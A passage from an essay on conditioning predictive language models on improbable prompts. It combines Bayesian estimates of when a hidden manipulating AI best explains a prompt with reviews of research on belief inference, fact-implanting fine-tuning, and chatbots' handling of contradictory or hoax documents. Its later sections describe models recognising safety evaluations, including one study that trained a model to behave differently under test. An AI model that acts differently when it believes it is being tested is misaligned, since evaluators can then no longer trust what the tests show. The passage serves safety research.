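The alignment headline shows how several of these remedies could work together. Suppose the original version, a complete solution published this month, has an *x* of 1 in 100,000. The user first asks for less, replacing the complete solution with a reliable lie detector for language models. Next, the user allows the report to come from any time in the next two years, which gives honest researchers more time but doubles *m* because others also have more time to build a dangerous AI.

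For the last revision, suppose a foundation has promised the detector project a large grant if the project wins a public random draw, and its chance of winning is 10%. The project's chance of success is 10% with the grant and 2% overall. In the prompt, the project won the draw and then succeeded, which has a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1 in 100. A hidden AI has a 20% chance of being able to fake the draw, so *s* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

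| What the prompt reports | *m* | *s* | *x* | Probability of a hidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete solution, this month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| A lie detector, this month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| A lie detector, within two years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1% |
| The same, after winning the draw | 1 in 5,000 | 0.28 | 1 in 100 | 0.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for less and allowing more time. With these numbers, mentioning the draw lowers the risk only if the AI has less than a 44% chance of being able to fake it. If the AI could always fake it, *s* would be 1 and the risk would be 2%, twice as high as without the draw.

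The table leaves out hoaxes. Suppose a hoax has a prior of 0.01 and would produce any of these reports one time in ten. The probability of a hoax is then about 5% for the lie detector within two years, without the draw. A trustworthy label with the newspaper's web address could reduce that to almost nothing, but the probability of a hidden AI would stay at about 1%.

Adding the same label to the original headline would be a mistake. Without the label, the headline has a 90% chance of being a hoax and a 9% chance of being the work of a hidden AI. A label that excludes hoaxes but not the AI raises the AI's probability to 91%, so the user would probably get a dangerous answer instead of a useless one. It is safer to make the request more likely first and then add the label.

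A lie detector is also only part of what the user wanted. If a complete solution needed ten such parts, and each request had an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one manipulated answer would be about 10%. That is far below 91%, but this calculation applies only if researchers could develop each part without knowing the other nine.

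## Do language models infer hidden causes from text at all?

These remedies assume that a model infers which explanations for its prompt are likely. If it only continues familiar patterns of words, the earlier calculations don't apply to it, and asking for a lie detector instead of a complete solution might not lower the risk. Researchers have tested the assumption by looking for representations of hidden causes in models' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) and by checking whether models' probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.

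### Why next-token training rewards inference

Training penalises a language model for giving low probability to the token that comes next, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Those frequencies depend on where the text came from, so the best forecast averages the predictions for each possible source, weighted by how probable that source is. A model with the lowest possible penalty must therefore predict as if it had inferred the source, however it works inside.

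*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In its theory, each training document comes from one of many hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. To predict a document well, a language model has to infer which process is producing it. Similarly, given three English words with their French translations, it would infer a bilingual word list and translate a fourth English word.

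*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for how much worse a predictor does when its forecasts differ from a Bayesian predictor's. If the data follow the Bayesian predictor's forecasts, the other predictor's expected extra surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two forecasts, summed over all tokens, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. The KL divergence measures how far apart the forecasts are, in bits, and is zero only if they are identical.

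Mistakes in rare contexts therefore add almost nothing to a model's average loss, and the whole argument concerns rare contexts. The AI-controlled source has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and is certain to produce a headline that has a one in a million chance on the ordinary explanation. Even if such sources existed at that rate, ignoring them would raise the loss by only about 0.0005 bits per document. Ignoring hoaxes, which have a prior of 1 in 100 and a one in ten chance of producing the headline, would raise it by about 16 times as much.

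Training directly rewards a model for recognising genres, authors and ordinary deceptions because these are common in real data. The model could learn to treat a hidden AI as a possible explanation for a text only by generalising from these cases or from what people have written about AI.

### Belief states in small transformers

Many different internal mechanisms could make a model behave as if it had inferred a source. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the inference itself in small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They trained each one on sequences from a hidden Markov model they chose, so they could calculate the correct posterior over its hidden states after every token. They call this posterior the belief state.

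One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 1 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, because the fixed 1 always comes right after a 0, and so the next digit must be 0.

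Different belief states can lead to the same forecast for the next digit. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence was "01", and has a three in four chance of being 1 if it was "10". A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this information.

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process with three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the trained network's 64 activations to the correct belief states, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, but when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

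A second process had 36 belief states, many with identical next-token forecasts. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). The network had kept information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. The researchers had to combine activations from every layer to recover all of it.

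*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the work to sequences that two interacting agents produce. Transformers trained on these sequences represented each agent's belief state separately and relied on these representations to make predictions. The staged-world argument requires a far more elaborate version of this ability, because the predictor has to work out what an AI would expect a user to ask.

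### Larger models and more natural text

Those networks had trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six ordinary open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They used 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", with no explanation. A model had to infer both how the process worked and which hidden state it was in.

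The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear readout recovered the correct belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and model. To test whether the models used this information, Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations for the last ten letters with those for a different belief state. The models' forecasts moved towards those implied by the new belief state. Inserting a random belief state did not move them towards that target.

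Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, typically predicted only about as accurately as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. The readout scored surprisingly well even on sequences with only short-range patterns, so a high R² may partly reflect how easily a regression finds structure in thousands of activations. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could learn to predict well.

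In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to English prose instead of the strings of letters. While a language model wrote ordinary documents, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the nudge switched to a neighbouring direction after about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents, without giving it any information about the nudges.

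An ideal observer who knew the whole set-up could identify the current direction 76% of the time. A readout from the new model's activations was right 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and matched the observer's full posterior with an R² of 0.49. For a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the figures were 52% and 0.41. Most of the performance therefore came from recognising the directions, and a smaller part from learning which ones tend to follow each other. Each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence, so the model must have combined information from many tokens.

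This is good evidence that transformers can perform something like back inference. But the hidden states in these experiments affected every token, so the models had constant practice at inferring them. Finding these states with a readout is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would consider a cause absent from its training data, or what prior it would give that cause.

### Do the probabilities follow Bayes' rule?

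In the earlier example of the article's opening word, the probability of the hidden explanation depended on which word the model sampled, but its average stayed at 9%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor can't change its forecast, on average, by reading text it generated, because its own samples contain no new evidence about the world.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains the property with a drug trial. A model is given the results for 50 of 100 patients, generates results for the next 49 and forecasts the last one. Over many repetitions, its average forecast for patient 100 should equal its forecast for patient 51. If the two differ, the model has in effect learned something from results it generated itself.

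Falck and colleagues tested several models, including Llama 2, Mistral and versions of GPT. In one experiment, the models saw 50 outcomes of an event with a fixed probability, like flips of a biased coin, and then generated more. Most models satisfied the property over 25 new outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations became more frequent over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

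A violation of this kind would mean that the model's explanation can drift as it writes. A long answer that starts in an honest world could become steadily more likely to end in a manipulated one, or the reverse, without evidence to justify the change.

Later results suggest that the drift is often brief. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Adding five independently sampled answers to the prompt greatly reduced the initial shift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. *Position* (2025) reports slight early violations even in networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, so a small violation is weak evidence that a model isn't making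 inferences.

Another test is whether order matters. The order of coin flips contains no information about the coin, so a Bayesian forecast ignores it, but language models often give different forecasts when the same examples appear in a different order. Chlon and colleagues accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 observations, with a small minimum imposed on every probability, two Qwen2.5 models lost only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction on simple tasks. Their forecasts were also closer to Bayesian ones than to simple frequency counts, which give zero probability to anything that has not happened yet.

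Such small average losses suggest that models handle common explanations well. They don't show whether a model gives a rare one the right odds, because even ignoring a hidden AI completely would increase its loss by only 0.0005 bits in the example above.

### Updating too weakly or too strongly

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models every number they needed to calculate the probabilities of eight fictional classes of protein. The prompts described the classes, the prior probability of each and how likely each was to produce various experimental results. Without step-by-step reasoning, newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. The models' final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

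Reasoning almost eliminated the errors in the newer models. When the calculation had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable program and matched the Bayesian model.

Current models can apply Bayes' rule very well to explanations that someone has listed for them. A prompt with only a headline lists none, so the model has to come up with explanations such as a hoax or a hidden AI, and assign their priors, itself. Filbry and colleagues also found that models contradicted themselves far more across conversations than within one. When the researchers asked about related events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini's answers did so in 10%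 of scenarios. A user who measures *x* with one prompt and conditions with another is working across separate conversations, where these contradictions were more common.

We can estimate how much a systematic error would matter. Falck and colleagues compare language models with "fractional" Bayesian predictors, which raise each likelihood to a power *α*. If *α* is below 1, evidence counts for less than it should. The odds of a hidden explanation become

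posterior odds = m / (1 − m) × (s / x)<sup>α</sup>

With *m* at 1 in 10,000 and *s* = 1, the floor varies enormously:

| *α* | Probability of the hidden explanation at *x* = 0.0001 | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | About 1 in 100 million |
| 1 | 50% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 99% | About 1 in 460 |

A model that updates too weakly would still favor the ordinary explanation when a headline is very improbable, while one that updates too strongly would favor a different explanation when the headline has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Experiments with coins and proteins can't show which row applies to explanations like a hidden AI, and *α* might differ between explanations.

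*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to detect one such error, which it calls belief entrenchment. If a model's initial opinion predicts which way that opinion will shift, something other than new evidence is driving the shift. A model entrenched in the ordinary explanation would resemble the first row of the table.

Even a model that updates perfectly can start from unsuitable assumptions. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) develops a test for this. In its example, Llama-2 7B learned from a prompt to classify film reviews, but guessed at random when asked whether two medical questions meant the same thing. Similarly, a predictor with a poor idea of how hoaxers write would misjudge them even if it updated perfectly.

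### When luck explains a high score

The same kind of inference causes trouble in a simpler setting. Some AI systems learn from records of past games and then play by predicting what a player would do in a game that ends with a given score. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that asking such a system for a high score can fail to produce good play when chance affects the outcome, because many of the high scores in the records came from risky moves that happened to succeed.

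Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 recorded players gamble and get the top score one time in ten, while the remaining player is skilled and always gets it. Gamblers then account for about 100 top scores for every one by the skilled player. A system that conditions its own play on a top score will therefore nearly always play like a gambler, and will get one only about 11% of the time.

This is a small example of back inference, and the inferred cause is not the one the user had in mind. The inference also changes as the condition becomes less probable. If the condition is four top scores in a row from the same player, a gambler has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting it, and the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of the skilled player. The rare explanation is now more likely than the common one, just as a hidden AI would become more likely than honest researchers in the headline example, except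 that here the user wants the rare explanation.

The game-playing system fails because it can copy a gambler's bet but can't reproduce the luck that made the bet win. A language model that predicts a lucky researcher doesn't have this problem, because the user can copy down any real discovery. To remedy the game-playing system's failure, Paster and colleagues conditioned on a strategy's average score instead of the score of a single game. A similar prompt for a language model would describe a research group with a good record, without saying that this project had succeeded.

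### How exact does the picture have to be?

Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, defended its approach in a 2024 post, *The Case for Predictive Models*. Hudson concedes that current models might be collections of heuristics with no deeper understanding, but argues that understanding causes is so useful for prediction that models must develop it before they become dangerous.

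A critic in the comments was willing to believe that language models generalise in a way that resembles conditioning, but doubted the plan to get safety research out of them by choosing the right conditions. That plan would need the resemblance to "hold extremely strongly in unlikely ways". It is hard to know what condition a prompt imposes, and users who reword it until the answers improve are selecting for good-looking answers without knowing why they look good, which is much like ordinary training by reward. The critic also expected models to notice that they are AIs, and perhaps then to perform only as well as an older AI such as GPT-3.5.

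Hudson mostly agreed about current models, but replied that more powerful ones are coming anyway. They will bring problems that hardly arise yet, such as predictions of manipulated observations, and people should understand these problems whatever they use the models for.

Hubinger and colleagues had already called back inference a "conceptual handle", so their argument doesn't need a literal Bayesian network inside the model. The belief-state experiments support them, since the networks learned to track posteriors without being designed to. But this reply doesn't settle how closely a model's behaviour has to match the ideal. The warning about improbable prompts requires only a rough match, in which the model gives hidden explanations more weight as the ordinary one becomes less plausible. Choosing a safe condition requires much more precision, because halving the weight of the evidence changes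 the floor by a factor of 10,000. The experiments so far support the warning better than they support the idea that anyone can calculate a floor.

### What training an assistant changes

Most people use models that have been further trained as assistants. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward, for instance from people who rate the answers. Hubinger and colleagues think this training can also work as a form of conditioning, though they are unsure whether "predictor" still best describes the model afterwards.

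The connection is exact in one idealised case. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, measured by KL divergence. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for an answer *y*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible trade-off is

P<sub>new</sub>(y) = P<sub>old</sub>(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The pre-trained model is the prior, and e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> takes the place of the likelihood, as if the model had observed that raters approved of the answer.

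Assistant training can therefore impose an improbable condition of its own. If one answer's reward is 7*β* higher than another's, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1,100, or 10 bits. A sincere expert and a manipulator who understands the raters might both write answers that earn approval. Training leaves the odds between them unchanged if their rewards are equal, but favours the manipulator if the raters prefer the manipulator's answers.

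Real training may not reach this optimum, and the resemblance to a predictor fades as the penalty gets weaker. When *β* is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, even if the pre-trained model gave it a very low probability. The answer then depends far more on what the graders reward than on which explanation of the prompt is most probable.

The experimental evidence on assistants is mixed. In the coin-flip tests, the largest GPT-3 model satisfied the martingale property better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may explain the decline. But these models differ in other ways too, and the Qwen2.5 models that came close to Bayesian forecasts were also instruction-tuned. So at least on simple tasks, assistant training does not destroy a model's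 ability to infer things from its context.

An assistant has to explain something different from what a pre-trained predictor does. It receives the alignment headline after a marker that opens the user's turn, so it can infer that the headline is almost certainly a prompt. It still has to infer whether the user copied a real article, invented one or is testing the model, and it can reply that the article looks fake instead of continuing it. But an assistant can also infer that the article is probably a hoax and play along because the user seems to want that, so its reply is less direct evidence of what it has inferred than a predictor's continuation would be.

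## What do current models do when shown something improbable?

An assistant can encounter an improbable claim in a document, its training data or a question about the news, or it can be in an improbable situation itself. If it does something like back inference, it should trust a claim less the more improbable the claim is, and favor the explanation that best accounts for what it has read. Researchers have measured this loss of trust far more often than they have recorded which explanation a model prefers.

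### Documents that contradict what a model knows

Many chatbots answer questions using documents from a search engine, and these documents sometimes contradict what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how far the answer in a document could be changed before a model stopped following it. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to 100 years, and replacing names with ones ranging from slightly wrong to comical.

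The models adopted an altered answer less often when the alteration was larger, and when they had given their own answer a high probability beforehand. GPT-4o, for example, put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, at 20 mg. It accepted passages that gave 30 mg, the correct figure, or 45 mg, but ignored those that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Even so, when GPT-4o's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, it followed the passage 61% of the time. Claude Opus had the lowest rate of the six models, at 31%.

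Wu and colleagues did not ask the models why they rejected a passage, but one of GPT-4o's answers suggests a possible reason. Asked for a man's birthplace without a passage, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv. When the passage gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which is correct. Unless something else in the passage identified the city, the model treated the name as a garbled version of a real one and inferred the original. When the passage named Sevastopol, a real city near Simferopol, GPT-4o repeated it.

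Models accepted some impossible claims. GPT-4o, for example, accepted a passage that gave the Olympic speed skating record for 10,000 metres as 19.6 seconds, which would require skating faster than sound. The benchmark's correct answer is listed as 49.45 seconds, which is also impossible, so at least one of its questions judges models against a wrong answer.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models, including the newer GPT-5.2, passages that contradicted their beliefs in either a plausible or an absurd way. They told the models to answer from their own knowledge whatever the passage contained. For example, if a model believes that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 answered from its own knowledge 89% of the time when the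 passage matched its belief, 72% when the passage was absurd and only 34% when the passage was wrong but plausible.

Improbability protects a model from false documents, but it also makes the model worse at accepting a document when the user wants it to. On questions that GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeable ones. Someone who writes "assume that the following report is true" above the alignment headline can't rely on the model to assume this.

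Models also react differently to different kinds of improbability. *ConflictBank*, which introduced a dataset of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, found that models react more to impossible dates and faulty logic than to plain misinformation, according to *MillStone* (2025). This gives some support to the earlier warning that small errors in an invented newspaper report can give it away.

### Which side of a contradiction is wrong?

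A model that detects a contradiction between a document and its own memory still has to determine which is wrong. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, apply Bayes' rule to this problem. The prior odds depend on how often documents of this kind are right when they contradict the model, and the likelihood ratio depends on evidence that distinguishes a bad document from a bad memory. They prove that the size of the disagreement doesn't help if it tends to be the same whichever is wrong.

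One test of this used AdaCAD, a method that makes a model follow a document more strongly the more the document changes its predictions. With wrong documents, the measured disagreement between Llama-3.1-8B's predictions with and without the document averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. On questions the model could answer correctly without a document, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents. Without AdaCAD, the model gave a wrong answer for 20% and usually gave no answer for the rest. Distrusting every surprising document would also fail, because the disagreement is about the same whether the model's own answer is right or wrong.

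Reading a document can also keep a model from using its own knowledge. After reading a wrong document, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8% of the questions it could answer correctly by itself. Pham and Tran's system raised this to 67% by first having the model note which claims in the document it could confirm or contradict.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, tried to teach a model to weigh a source's reliability against its own confidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own a probability of *p*. A source that is right with probability *r* then asserts the other one. The odds of the other answer become

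(1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

which is greater than 1 only if *r* is greater than *p*. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore overturn a belief that the model holds with 70% confidence, but not one that it holds with 80%.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters simply to accept more corrections made it less able to screen out unreliable sources. It had never accepted a reliable source's corrections and now accepted 97% of them, but it stopped rejecting corrections from a source no better than chance, 85% of which it had rejected before. When the training examples instead stated each source's reliability and the model was rewarded for responding correctly to it, the model made the correct decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. However, it relied on the figure in the source's own testimony even when a separate record of the source's accuracy contradicted it, so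 a hoaxer could mislead it by claiming to be right 95% of the time.

### False facts implanted through training

A developer can also put an improbable claim into a model's training data. In synthetic document fine-tuning, an AI writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that assume a false claim is true, and the developer trains a model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, with 40,000 documents for each. The researchers then checked whether the model used the claim in other tasks and defended it when challenged.

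Most of the beliefs held up well, but the least plausible were fragile. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to distinguish the false facts from true statements.

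| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| An earlier event that never happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
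| An obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probes might have been detecting a peculiarity of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief in them. One probe responded partly to how "normal" a statement was, and the documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does.

Before any of this training, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to each false fact. These probabilities explained about 60% of the variation in most of their measures of how well the training implanted the facts. The model's ratings of the facts' plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted these measures much less well.

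So far this looks like a Bayesian learner that needs more evidence for less probable claims. But the researchers then put a warning at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the obvious errors, even though the models readily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly.

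A reader who took the warning into account would have learned nothing from the documents, because someone trying to implant a claim writes the same text whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so 40,000 documents from one deceiver provide no more evidence than one. In training, the models evidently absorbed the more plausible claims without working out why the documents existed. After training, a 32-billion-parameter model rarely abandoned the implanted belief even when it spent longer thinking critically about a question.

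By contrast, a model can use a false claim in its prompt while representing it as untrue. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false claims in a marked field of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. They also translated the model's activations into words and found terms like "false" and "wrong" far more often than when the prompt contained no such claim.

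They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in the marked field before each document. They wanted the model to treat anything in that field as its own knowledge, including facts it had never seen in training. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact as known rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. The words for falsehood also mostly disappeared from the activations.

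This is an early, limited version of the "omniscient narrator" that James Lucassen wanted, who could tell a predictor what is true instead of what someone reported. It was easier to argue the model out of these beliefs than out of beliefs from training on a single fact. The method also worked worst for events after the end of the original training data, which would include a solution to alignment. The model tended to attribute such events to the prompt.

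### True news that chatbots denied

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots about it and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Claude first said it had no record of such an event, but then searched the web and gave an accurate summary with ten news sources.

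The chatbots that denied the news also explained why someone might believe it. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", among other things. Perplexity, an AI search engine, suggested "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". These explanations correspond to the hoaxes and fiction in the earlier list of hidden explanations. Neither chatbot suggested a simulation or an AI staging events.

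Their suspicion had some basis. Tuquero (2026), in *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, describes fake pictures, including one of soldiers escorting Maduro. But people make far more fake pictures of a raid when a real one is in the news, so the fakes were also evidence that something had happened.

The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so the lack of any record of a raid in 2026 was no evidence against it. The low prior probability of a raid still counted against it, but the user's question was evidence for it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to such a raid having just happened. Perhaps one question in 100 would mention the raid if it were real, compared with one in a million if it were not. The question then multiplies the odds by 10,000 and raises the probability of a raid to about 91% before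 the model has searched for anything.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT first got WIRED's question wrong because it did not search the web. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in those two days. Claude's training data had also ended long before the raid, and it recovered by searching. This evidence supports a failure to search as a better explanation than that of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, who thought the denials showed that these models are stuck in the past.

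A model may deny that an event happened even when shown news articles about it. In Mendelson (2026), *Gaslit by AI*, a user describes asking Microsoft's Copilot about the indictment of James Comey, a former director of the FBI. Copilot denied that Comey had been indicted and called the news articles the user supplied "fake". When he mentioned that MSNOW (the new name of MSNBC) had covered the story, Copilot replied that no such network existed.

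This is only one person's account, but it shows how an out-of-date model can mistake good evidence for a sign of fraud. If a news network isn't in a model's training data, the model may infer that someone most likely made the network up. Jean Saint-Amans reasoned similarly when he took a mayor's statement about 300 witnesses to falling stones as further proof that country people were gullible.

Models may be especially likely to reject true reports of scientific breakthroughs. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models consistently overestimated how long future advances would take and were overconfident about whether they were feasible. A model that overestimates these times would give a real breakthrough too low an *x*, and so might infer a hoax too readily.

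### Situations that a model takes for a test

A model that becomes suspicious during a safety test is often right, because researchers put AI systems in invented situations, such as a chance to sabotage someone's research, to find out how they would behave in real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI systems, so a model that knows this could reasonably conclude that it is being tested.

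Suppose one task in 1,000 is a safety test, and a chance to sabotage important research appears in one test in ten but only one real task in a million. A model that detects such a chance should then assign a probability of about 99% to being in a test. This inference by an assistant is analogous to a predictor's inference that its text is a prompt.

AISI tries to make its scenarios realistic, and compares them with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. In terms of the earlier newspaper example, this makes the details equally likely in a test and in real use, so they cancel out. But the central event, an opportunity to sabotage something important, is still evidence of a test, and only a change in real use would remove that evidence. If one real task in 1,000 offered the same opportunity, the probability of a test would fall from 99% to 9%.

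Models seem to distinguish tests from real use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models. In each model's most informative layer, the probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is only moderate, and the probes might be detecting the style of test questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

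Counts of how often models voice suspicion can include false positives. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to search transcripts for signs of suspicion, such as an AI system calling its task a "scenario" or a "simulation". A manual review found that every apparent case from a model other than Claude was mistaken or ambiguous. A model can use these words for ordinary reasons, for instance when a programmer asks it to write a simulation.

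It is also unclear how much a model's stated suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found little effect in reasoning models. But a model's internal representation of being tested can have a large effect. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

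### A disease that does not exist

Chatbots can also treat a hoax as real when its text states that it is made up. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team uploaded two fake studies of an invented condition, bixonimania, to a preprint server, a website for research papers that journals have not reviewed. They wanted to see how easily false information would spread through chatbots. Stokel-Walker's Nature article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026) reports that a results section contained the words "this entire paper is made up". Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) quotes a social media post saying that the papers also included thanks to Starfleet Academy, a fictional school from *Star Trek*.

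By April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania as real. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of the replies answered questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention bixonimania, so the chatbots were not just accepting a name a user had supplied.

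People made the same mistake. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* describes how three researchers in India cited the fake studies as genuine in a paper that the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published and later retracted.

Anyone who read the studies carefully should have recognized them as hoaxes. Suppose that one medical preprint in 1,000 is a hoax, that one hoax in 100 contains a sentence saying it is made up, and that one genuine paper in ten million contains such a sentence by accident. On that evidence alone, a preprint with such a sentence is about 100 times as likely to be a hoax as to be genuine.

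The chatbots may never have made that comparison. A search engine often supplies only a title and a few lines of a document, which might leave out both the confession and the mention of Starfleet Academy. If a chatbot had learned about bixonimania in training, the experiments with implanted facts suggest that a warning in the text would have made little difference, because the claim was plausible given that screens emit blue light and people do get sore eyes.

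The medical format may also have helped. Omar, a researcher Nature interviewed, said that models make more such errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. Professional writing is some evidence that a claim is true, but a hoaxer can easily imitate it. A hoax can also work without looking like research. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that a BBC journalist wrote a blog post full of invented facts and that both chatbots soon repeated them.

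### What separates credulity from suspicion?

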